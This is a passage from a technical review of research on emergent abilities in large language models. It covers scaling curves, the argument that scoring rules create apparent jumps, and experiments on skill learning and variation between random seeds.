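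*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of the 450 contributors to BIG-bench, says the project found gradual improvement on tasks that rely on knowledge or memory, and breakthroughs on tasks with several steps or brittle scoring rules. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which BIG-bench tasks were emergent. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, and the highest shares were in areas such as analogies, word meanings and truthfulness. Classifications differ for at least one task, on the periodic table. Berti and colleagues report high breakthroughness for it, but Wei and colleagues list it as improving smoothly.

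Wei and colleagues' appendix sorts 210 tasks:

| Scaling curve | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Improved smoothly | 58 |
| First rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 |
| First rose above chance with PaLM | 42 |
| No model above chance | 45 |
| None of these | 40 |

Models before PaLM had scored near chance on 87 of the tasks in the table. PaLM beat chance on 42 of them but not on the other 45, which gives a rough base rate of 48% for the forecasting problem. PaLM's largest model used about five times as much compute as the largest model in LaMDA, another Google family with up to 137 billion parameters. This is a single comparison between families that also differ in training data, so the rate may not apply to other cases.

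### Four meanings of "emergent"

People who call an ability emergent may mean that it rises sharply with scale, that a model acquires it suddenly during training, that nobody foresaw it, or that it is qualitatively new. These properties are often discussed together, but each can occur without the others.

GPT-3's accuracy on addition rises sharply with scale. The ability is not new, since computers have always been able to add, and a developer who trained the same series of models again would expect the jump. The curve has one point for each finished model, so it does not show whether the ability appeared suddenly during training. The largest model may have learned to add gradually.

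Grokking is the standard example of an ability that appears suddenly during training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network learning modular addition, a simple form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network first memorises its training examples and fails on new sums. Much later, with no change in the network's size or its training data, it suddenly starts to solve the new sums too. Researchers who repeat the experiment now expect this effect.

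An ability can also surprise people without any change in the model. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found inputs that made the game discuss any topic, which gave them unintended access to GPT-3's general abilities. GPT-3 already had those abilities, and people who used it directly knew about them. Whether an ability is unforeseen therefore depends on who is using the model and which inputs they have tried.

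Finally, a qualitative change can occur even when scores improve smoothly. GPT-3 set records on two question-answering benchmarks, TriviaQA and PiQA, after seeing only a few examples, whereas the previous record holders had received extra training for the task. This helped move the field from task-specific models towards general-purpose ones. Wei and colleagues point out that the scores followed smooth, predictable curves, so these abilities are not necessarily emergent by their definition.

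### A score that falls before it rises

In the simplest picture of emergence, the score is flat and then rises, but some tasks behave differently. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest they ran to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes.

One winner, Hindsight Neglect, presents ten worked examples about bets. Each gives the odds and the outcome and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. In the examples, people always win when the odds are good and lose when they are bad. In the test question, someone wins despite bad odds, on a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The right answer is still no, because such a bet loses about $47 on average. McKenzie and colleagues found that models' accuracy started near 50%, which is chance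 on a yes/no question, and fell below it at around 10^22 FLOP.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, which has the same first author as the emergence paper, then tested PaLM:

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Score on Hindsight Neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^20 | 46.7% |
| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10^22 | 20.0% |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 44.8% |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 88.3% |

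OpenAI found the same reversal with GPT-4. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that the question contains an easier distractor task, though they call this explanation speculative. On this account, small models can do neither task and guess. Medium-sized models judge the bet by its outcome, which gives the wrong answer, and large models can weigh the odds.

The ability fits the definition in that it is absent in small models and present in large ones. Extrapolation is even less accurate here than on a flat curve, because the trend from the first two models points in the wrong direction. However, the score does not stay near random up to a threshold. A model that scores 20% on a yes/no test must have learned something, even if it is the wrong thing.

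A chance-level score can mean that a model is guessing, or that accuracy is passing through 50% as it rises with scale. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 44.8% and the smallest model scored 46.7%. These scores are too close to distinguish, because the test has 315 questions and the standard error is about 2.8 points. But the 62-billion-parameter model used about 1,200 times as much compute and was partway between failing systematically and succeeding.

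With PaLM included, performance was U-shaped on six of the eleven tasks as models grew, kept getting worse on four and improved throughout on one. The label "U-shaped" is also generous. On Negation QA, a two-choice test with a "not" inserted into each question, the scores in order of model size were 43.7%, 46.3%, 29.0% and 40.0%, so even the largest model was below chance. On Modus Tollens, a test of logical inference, the smallest PaLM model scored 100% and the next one 0%. Both models probably gave the same answer every time, in which case even the perfect score is not evidence of the ability.

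### A smaller model with the "large-model" ability

"Scale" in the definition could mean parameters or compute, and neither alone predicts whether a model has an ability. In "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion score near chance, while PaLM with 62 billion does better than chance. PaLM 62B also used slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. They suggest that differences in architecture and PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, may explain the result, but nobody has tested each difference separately.

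These 14 tasks are a third of the 42 that first rose above chance with PaLM. A forecaster who knew only the next model's compute would have had no reason to expect a change on them. Similarly, one method of training models to follow written instructions helped only at about 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon achieved similar behaviour with 11 billion by using a different architecture.

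Later small models make it even more important to specify whether scale means parameters or compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, one of the models Van Duijn and colleagues list, on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. By the usual formula, its training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's compute, although it has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters. An ability that appears in both models may contradict a parameter threshold without contradicting a compute threshold.

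Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the scale at which an ability emerges is not a fixed property of the ability. The threshold therefore depends on the training recipe, and a forecast from a scaling ladder applies only if the large model is trained with the same recipe as the smaller ones.

### An ability that needs step-by-step prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. In the emergence paper, it beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Wei and colleagues count the technique as emergent because it doesn't help smaller models.

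The prompt also changes which abilities a model appears to have. In the Inverse Scaling Prize task Into the Unknown, the model chooses which of two facts would help answer a question. Wei, Kim and colleagues gave PaLM one solved example, with or without the reasoning behind it.

| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example, answer only | 52.2% | 50.8% | 28.4% | 47.5% |
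| One example with reasoning | 47.4% | 54.6% | 60.4% | 83.4% |

With the answer-only prompt, the largest model scores slightly below chance and seems to lack the ability. With a few lines of reasoning added, the same model gets five out of six questions right. Whether the ability is present therefore depends on the prompt, so the definition must specify one. Forecasters also face a risk unrelated to scale, because someone may discover a better prompt after the forecast, which would raise existing models' scores.

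Even ordinary few-shot examples can determine whether a model scores well above random guessing. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guess on all but two tasks, one testing memory and the other grammar.

### A model that cannot follow the answer format

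A model may also fail a test because it cannot give its answer in the required form. The closest example in the PaLM results is Resisting Correction, which asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. The 1-billion-parameter model chose correctly 96.1% of the time when the testers compared the probabilities of two possible continuations, but it scored 0.8% when it had to write out its reasoning and finish with a set phrase and the answer.

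The small model could evidently recognise the right continuation, so 0.8% is a poor measure of that ability. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that small models are bad at step-by-step reasoning, but we cannot tell from the score alone whether the reasoning or the final format went wrong. Under a literal reading of the definition, copying a sentence would be emergent under one procedure, where the 8-billion-parameter model scores 87.4%, but already present at the smallest scale under the other.

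Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, guarded against a similar problem when they tested whether small models learn "who did what to whom" from pretraining alone. They froze the main part of each network and trained a simple readout on top. Their questions used a separator symbol that the models had never seen in that role, so a low score might have meant only that a model could not parse the question. To prevent this, they also trained the models' representations of the input tokens. They did the same with untrained networks to check how much of the result came from this adjustment.

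### How researchers use the term now

Griffiths and Musolesi also show how much the meaning of "emergent" has changed, since they apply it to any ability that pretraining alone has put into the network's weights. Their four models, from smallest to largest, scored 36.4, 39.6, 43.6 and 44.7 on a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with the right answer, while the untrained networks scored 24 to 26. The smallest model already has some of the ability and the larger ones improve on it gradually, so the ability is not emergent under the 2022 definition.

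Berti and colleagues surveyed the literature and found no agreed definition of emergent abilities. The 2022 definition is the most common in research, while the media often use the term to mean learning from examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues favour a stricter standard that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell proposed in 2025, which requires researchers to identify a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. An abrupt scaling curve is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this standard. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists examples under the 2022 definition, and according to Berti and colleagues, most of them remain untested against the stricter standard.

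The 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues still introduces emergent abilities with the older definition, as abilities that appear suddenly once model size or compute crosses a threshold. It then immediately raises the objection that the scoring rule may create the jump.

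## The argument that the jumps come from the scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. In their view, a model's outputs on a task improve steadily with scale, not sharply and unpredictably as others had claimed, and the scoring rule turns this improvement into an abrupt rise.

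Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument in 2022. They wrote that exact matching of long answers could make small, compounding gains look like emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because performance also jumps on classification tasks, which don't require long answers, and because the quality of intermediate reasoning steps also rises suddenly.

### From steady loss to an abrupt score

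The argument starts from the observation that loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law without a floor:

loss = (N/c)^(−a)

Here N is the number of parameters, and a and c are positive constants. Since the loss for a token is −ln p, the probability of the right token is p = e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. An exact-match score, however, gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

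accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L·loss)

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of each right token | Loss per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 95%, half as large a gain, adds 49. The last column, L(1 − p), approximates the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. It falls in proportion to the error rate and shows no jump.

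The first row also shows how a small test can make a weak ability look absent. A model that picked ten digits at random would be right once in ten billion attempts, so 0.1% is far above chance. But a test of 200 questions would probably record no correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues list small tests as a second cause of apparent emergence, and too few large models on the curve as a third.

On a multiple-choice test, they attribute the jumps to a cut-off instead, because the model earns nothing when it ranks the right option a close second. Their smoother alternative is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and that option's true value, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

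### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could query at the time, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar jump. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual.

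They then generated more test questions, and on the larger test every model scored above chance even by exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts. Models that had seemed unable to do the sums had a low but measurable success rate. This result is more useful to a forecaster because it concerns the original score.

The evidence that the curve is smooth is weaker. It comes from four models, the largest 26 times the size of the next, and almost any measure can look smooth across four points.

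### Which BIG-bench scores jump

For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-bench results, because outsiders could not query most of the other models with reported jumps. Using the emergence score that divides the range of results by the median step, they found possible emergence under at most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring measures. Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities included cases under four measures, and exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of them.

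The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how common those two measures are. If they also accounted for 92% of all BIG-bench results, jumps would be no more frequent under them than under the others. Rescoring the same model on the same task with a different measure is a better test. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available through BIG-bench. On tasks where LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

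However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a model's Brier score can fall without the model learning the task. On a four-choice question, a model that gives each option 25% gets a score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that gives 100% to a randomly chosen option averages 1.5. A model could therefore halve its average Brier score just by spreading its probability evenly across the options.

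Schaeffer and colleagues add that some jumps may be due to chance, since with at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about ten model families, a few combinations are likely to show one. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but multiplying those figures gives 88,000.

### Creating jumps in vision models

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create abrupt gains in vision models, where they knew of none, by changing only the score. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the same networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also improved steadily on single characters, but their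 scores appeared to jump when they had to get several in a row right.

In AIhub's interview *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), Miranda called this an interventional experiment. The experiment shows that a scoring rule can create a jump, but it can't show that scoring rules created the jumps in language models.

The published paper by Schaeffer and colleagues says that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. The preprint stated that the researcher's choice of measure creates emergent abilities, while the published version says only that it can explain them. Schaeffer also told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

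### How fast the loss has to fall

The argument assumes that loss falls smoothly. Strong evidence supports this for average loss on ordinary text, but p^L depends on the loss on the answers to one task, which can behave very differently.

GPT-3's results on three-digit addition allow a rough check of the formula, which implies that −ln(accuracy) = L × loss. Accuracy rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion, so −ln(accuracy) fell from 2.53 to 0.22. If the formula holds, the loss per token on those answers fell about 11-fold, whatever the value of L, while the model grew 13-fold. Average loss falls by only about 18% over the same range, according to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size. The scoring rule therefore doesn't explain why the models got so much better at these sums so quickly. An 11-fold fall can still be smooth, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't insist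 on any particular power law, but nobody could have inferred a fall that large from the pretraining loss.

Miranda told AIhub that sharp jumps should occur even with one-token answers and that longer answers make them worse. If the loss follows a power law, multiplying it by the answer length L has the same effect as replacing c with c·L^(1/a). On a logarithmic axis of parameter count, this moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. With a = 0.5, a model needs 100 times as many parameters to reach the same score on ten-token answers as on one-token answers. Abilities look more emergent on tasks with long answers because more of the available models are still on the flat part of the curve.

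### Dependence between tokens

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the tokens of an answer are not independent. This matters less than it might seem, because under exact match a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong (*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, 2026). The only probabilities that matter are therefore those of each token when all the earlier ones are right. Multiplying these gives exactly the chance that a model sampling from its own probabilities produces the whole answer, with no assumption of independence.

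The larger problem is using the same value of p for every step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked for a running total as the words arrived one at a time. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. At a constant 99% per step, a model would have a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below that chance within 15 steps.

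Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. This cannot lower an exact-match score, because the first mistake already makes the answer wrong. But late steps were less accurate than early ones even when the researchers supplied an error-free history, so a forecast for long answers that used the value of p from short ones would be too optimistic.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that p^L is too pessimistic for ordinary prose. They estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the surrounding words make the rest nearly certain. If an answer has n tokens, of which k are key tokens, their formula is

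accuracy ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two kinds of token. If k grows more slowly than n, a longer answer costs less accuracy than p^L implies. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled this model from other researchers' findings, and say that nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark. In a sum, nearly every digit is a key token, which may be why GPT-3's scores fell geometrically.

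Differences between questions can cause even larger errors. Suppose p is 0.99 on half of the ten-token questions and 0.5 on the other half. The model gets about 45% of the answers right, but its average loss of 0.35 corresponds to a p of 0.70, which gives a predicted accuracy of only 0.70^10, or 3%. The method of producing the answer also matters. If a model always writes its most probable token, and the right token has a probability of 60% at every position, it gets the whole answer right every time, although 0.6^10 is 0.6%.

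### When only a complete answer counts

In the most direct reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argues that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Miranda answers that schools do give partial credit to a student who forgets to carry a one, because a single mistake doesn't show that the student can't do mathematics. Partial credit makes sense for finding out what a model has learned, but a company deciding whether to let the model handle its accounts needs exact match.

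The strict score matters more as tasks get longer. Sinha and colleagues solve p^L = 0.5 for L to find how many steps a model can complete with an even chance of making no mistakes, which gives ln 0.5/ln p. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, increases that length tenfold, from 69 steps to 693.

In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak imagines an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jumps increases steadily with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the jumps vary around their average with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The athlete clears the hurdle on 0.003% of attempts when the average is 80 cm, 2% at 90 cm, 50% at 100 cm and 98% at 110 cm. A coach who recorded only successes would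 see almost none until the average reached about 90 cm, but one who measured the height of the jumps could predict when the athlete would succeed.

*From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general form, in which accuracy is the probability that an underlying score Z exceeds a threshold τ. Accuracy rises more abruptly when Z varies less. If the athlete's jumps had a standard deviation of 20 cm, the success rate would climb gradually, from 16% at an average jump of 80 cm to 69% at 110 cm. Similarly, the cut-off in multiple-choice scoring may make one question flip from wrong to right at a particular scale, but the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions flip at about the same scale.

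Barak doubts that all emergent abilities are mirages. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require several steps to go right in sequence, and people may not know how to break a task into predictable parts before a model has solved it. A developer who could perfectly forecast a larger model's loss might still not know which new tasks the model would solve.

### Choosing the measure after the jump

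Schaeffer and colleagues picked token edit distance and the Brier score after the jumps were known. A researcher with enough freedom to choose can find a measure that makes almost any past curve look smooth, just as the measures chosen in the vision experiments made smooth curves look abrupt. A curve that looks smooth under a measure chosen afterward is therefore weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the jump.

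Neither measure is contrived. The Brier score comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, and partial credit for nearly correct answers is an ordinary idea. Researchers can also try the same measures on new tasks and new models. If the curves stayed smooth there, the objection that the measures were chosen in hindsight would be much weaker.

A smooth measure may still track the wrong skill. If a model writes four random digits as the answer to a sum, on average 3.6 of them are wrong. If it learns to estimate the size of the answer and always gets the first digit right, the average falls to 2.7. The model has improved, but it still gets only one sum in 1,000 completely right, and it may be no closer to learning how to carry.

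Wei says a smooth surrogate would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict the score they care about from smaller models. When he wrote his reply, he had seen no substantial evidence that any surrogate made this possible, and the loss his team measured on BIG-bench tasks had not.

### Jumps under smoother measures

Some jumps remain when the measure is changed. In one of Wei's examples, the loss has a large kink when models transcribe text into the International Phonetic Alphabet. On a modified arithmetic task, the loss is only slightly smoother than the accuracy. Wei also shows measures that award partial credit rising sharply at the same scale as strict ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* also reports jumps under smooth measures when performance is plotted against pretraining loss.

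Other evidence comes from following one model through training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes at the same point in training in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produces and the make-up of its vocabulary. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) examines the loss on individual examples, which can change abruptly without this showing in the average. These studies don't compare finished models of different sizes, so they don't directly refute Schaeffer and colleagues.

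*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the scoring.

### Using a signal below the floor

Where the scoring argument does apply, a forecaster can extrapolate the loss even when every model scores zero. Suppose that answers are ten tokens long, and that one small model gives each right token a probability of 25%, while another, trained with ten times the compute, gives it 50%. Both would probably score zero on a test of 200 questions. But their losses per token are 1.39 and 0.69, so the tenfold increase in compute has halved the loss. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, a model with 100 times the compute of the better one will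 have a loss of 0.17, and the formula gives an exact-match score of 18%.

Small errors in the trend change the forecast a lot. The forecast would be 12% if each tenfold increase divided the loss by 1.8 instead of 2, and 24% if it divided the loss by 2.2. The forecaster also has to choose the measure before seeing the jump and check that it follows a trend on the task being forecast.

Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous measures for forecasting, or much larger tests when the strict score matters. A forecaster who uses a continuous measure still has to convert the result into accuracy. This is especially difficult on multiple-choice tests, where accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options.

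## Whether models learn some abilities abruptly

The scoring argument doesn't explain cases where the loss on the answers also drops abruptly. Researchers have studied such cases mostly in small networks, where they can repeat a training run hundreds of times and examine the network as it learns. They have found that a network either has or lacks some skills, and that repeating the same training recipe can produce networks with different skills.

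### Discrete skills and a smooth loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or the procedure for continuing a numbered list. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The model also assumes that the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1). If learning a quantum lowers the loss on the tokens that need it from b to a, a network that has learned the first n quanta has an average loss of about

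L = a + K·(b − a)·n^(−α)

where K depends only on α. This is a power law with a floor, like the scaling laws for pretraining loss, although the network gains each quantum in a single step.

Suppose, for example, that α = 1 and that a token's loss falls from 3 to 1 when the network learns the quantum needed to predict that token.

| Quanta learned | Average loss | Loss above the floor | Loss on tokens that need the 50th quantum |
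|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.116 | 0.116 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.059 | 0.059 | 3 |
| 40 | 1.030 | 0.030 | 3 |
| 80 | 1.015 | 0.015 | 1 |
| 160 | 1.008 | 0.008 | 1 |

Each doubling roughly halves the loss above the floor, so a forecaster could predict the average loss in the last two rows from the first three. The first three rows of the last column give no basis for predicting its later values. The tokens that need the 50th quantum make up only 0.024% of the text, and learning that quantum lowers the average loss by about 0.0005.

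If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, doubling the network's size doubles n, so the exponent for model size is α. If a network needs to see a fixed number of examples of each quantum, the exponent for data is α/(α+1). Hutter's model, in which a learner memorises an item after seeing it once, gives the same exponent for data.

Michaud and colleagues point out that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. If a skill helps predict one token in 10 million and takes 10,000 examples to learn, a model needs about 100 billion tokens to acquire it. This calculation requires no test scores from small models, but the forecaster would have to know in advance how many examples the skill takes to learn.

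To check the theory, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset that satisfies its assumptions. Each input contains 100 random bits and a label identifying one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network must determine whether a specific set of three bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks are much more common than others. As the networks got more neurons or more data, their average loss followed a power law, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat up to a certain scale and then fell.

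Real text supports the theory less clearly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for several sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens depend on several quanta. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and that without several seeds at each size, some of the sharp drops could be noise. They also sorted tokens into groups that seemed to draw on the same skill. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of 1.24, while the scaling law implied 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this was a weak test.

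Researchers still use the theory. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to explain why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should also scale better. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates the scaling exponent for training steps. The theory also treats quanta as independent, although many tasks require several skills together.

### Tasks that need several skills at once

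Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, describe a simple model of such tasks. Suppose that at each training step a network has a probability p of learning a skill it lacks, and that it never forgets one. After t steps, it has learned any given skill with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t. If a task needs n skills and the network learns them independently, the probability that it has all of them is

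P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 1%, this gives:

| Training steps | Task needing 1 skill | Task needing 3 skills | Task needing 10 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 6% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 25% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 65% | 24% |
| 300 | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Success on the ten-skill task comes later and rises more steeply than on the one-skill task. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires about a 22-fold increase in training when the task needs one skill, but only about a 2.9-fold increase when it needs ten. At step 100 the network still almost always fails the ten-skill task, although on average it has already learned six of the ten skills. Testing each skill separately would have shown this progress.

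Okawa and colleagues tested the idea on an image generator. They trained it on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, using only four of the eight combinations. By about the 20th pass through the data, it could draw new combinations that differed from a training picture in one property. At around the 40th pass, it began to draw small blue triangles, which differed from every training picture in at least two properties. These took longer because most of the training pictures were red, so the model was slow to learn to draw in blue.

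Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. This product works like p^L in the scoring argument, with skills in place of tokens. An additive score rose much more smoothly, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the jump is in the model or in the score.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) about 20 billion tokens apart. In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the combined task no earlier than its components. In 19 it learned the combined task before one component, and in 3 before both.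 So a model that fails a component test probably can't do the combined task either.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop during training from the curves of tasks that the model represented similarly internally. Their predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. However, they worked out each task's representation only from questions the model answered correctly, so a forecaster whose models all fail the task would have no representation to use.

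*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) estimates how much scale it takes to combine skills. Under its assumptions, if a model performs reasonably well on single skills, one ten times larger in scale will do about as well on pairs of skills, one a hundred times larger on groups of four, and one a thousand times larger on groups of eight. These are minimum gains, so real models could learn to combine skills sooner.

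### Runs that differ only in their seed

The discussion so far has treated each skill as having a definite scale at which a model can learn it. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that chance also plays a large part in whether a model learns a skill. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed.

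At many model sizes, the scores fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that also worked on longer numbers, and the others had not. As the models grew, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, with one exception, and so did the average score. But the most common score stayed low and then jumped at a certain size, much like the curve of an emergent ability.

Suppose that a run scores 90 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and that the chance of success rises gradually with model size. The average score across many runs then rises smoothly, but each run still scores either 0 or 90.

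| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average of many runs | 9 | 27 | 45 | 63 | 81 |
| One run at each size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Another run at each size | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Each run scores either 0 or 90, but the average score rises by 18 points with each increase in model size. A developer who trains only one model of each size would not see this gradual rise. In 57% of such series, the score jumps from 0 to 90 once and stays there, at a size that depends on luck. In 41%, a larger model scores 0 after a smaller one has scored 90.

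Repeating runs with different seeds would also help researchers detect the ability earlier. The smallest model succeeds in one run out of ten, so a single run has a 10% chance of revealing that the ability is within reach, while 22 runs have a 90% chance of revealing it at least once. Averaging over seeds has improved one of the forecasting methods described later. Using the same seed number at every size does not replace repeated runs because, as Zhao and colleagues note, it gives models of different sizes unrelated starting points.

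Some thresholds do exist. In the series of models with increasing depth, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, and did so abruptly. Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the minimum capacity the task requires. Most seeds succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one model per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

Even the average isn't always smooth. In an experiment on forming English questions, the average over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to 80% when the researchers raised the share of training sentences that favoured the correct grammatical rule to 10%. In a counting task, the average fell and then rose as models became wider, while the average of the successful runs kept improving. A changing success rate might therefore also explain some of the U-shaped curves seen in language models.

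Exact-match scoring doesn't explain the clusters. In the addition task, they remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

They also tried a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. To avoid training it from scratch many times, they made 80 copies with the last attention layer and the output layer reset to random values, then trained them on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies formed two clusters, one scoring near 0% on MMLU and the other 25% or more. The loss on MMLU also formed clusters, but the loss on the training text did not. With the same mixture, a model three times as large consistently scored around 25% or better.

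However, 25% is only chance level. The clusters differed mainly in whether the models answered in the required format, so this experiment is evidence about learning a format rather than gaining knowledge. The copies also shared most of their starting parameters, so they may have varied less than independent runs would.

### Attention patterns at the moment of the jump

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined when individual training runs learn a skill and what changes inside the model at that moment. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds of each. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, with checkpoints at most 1,000 steps apart. They counted a skill as learned when the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

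In one task, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, the models trained from all ten seeds learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds at the same size. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Since this probability is a continuous measure, scoring answers as right or wrong can't have caused the jump.

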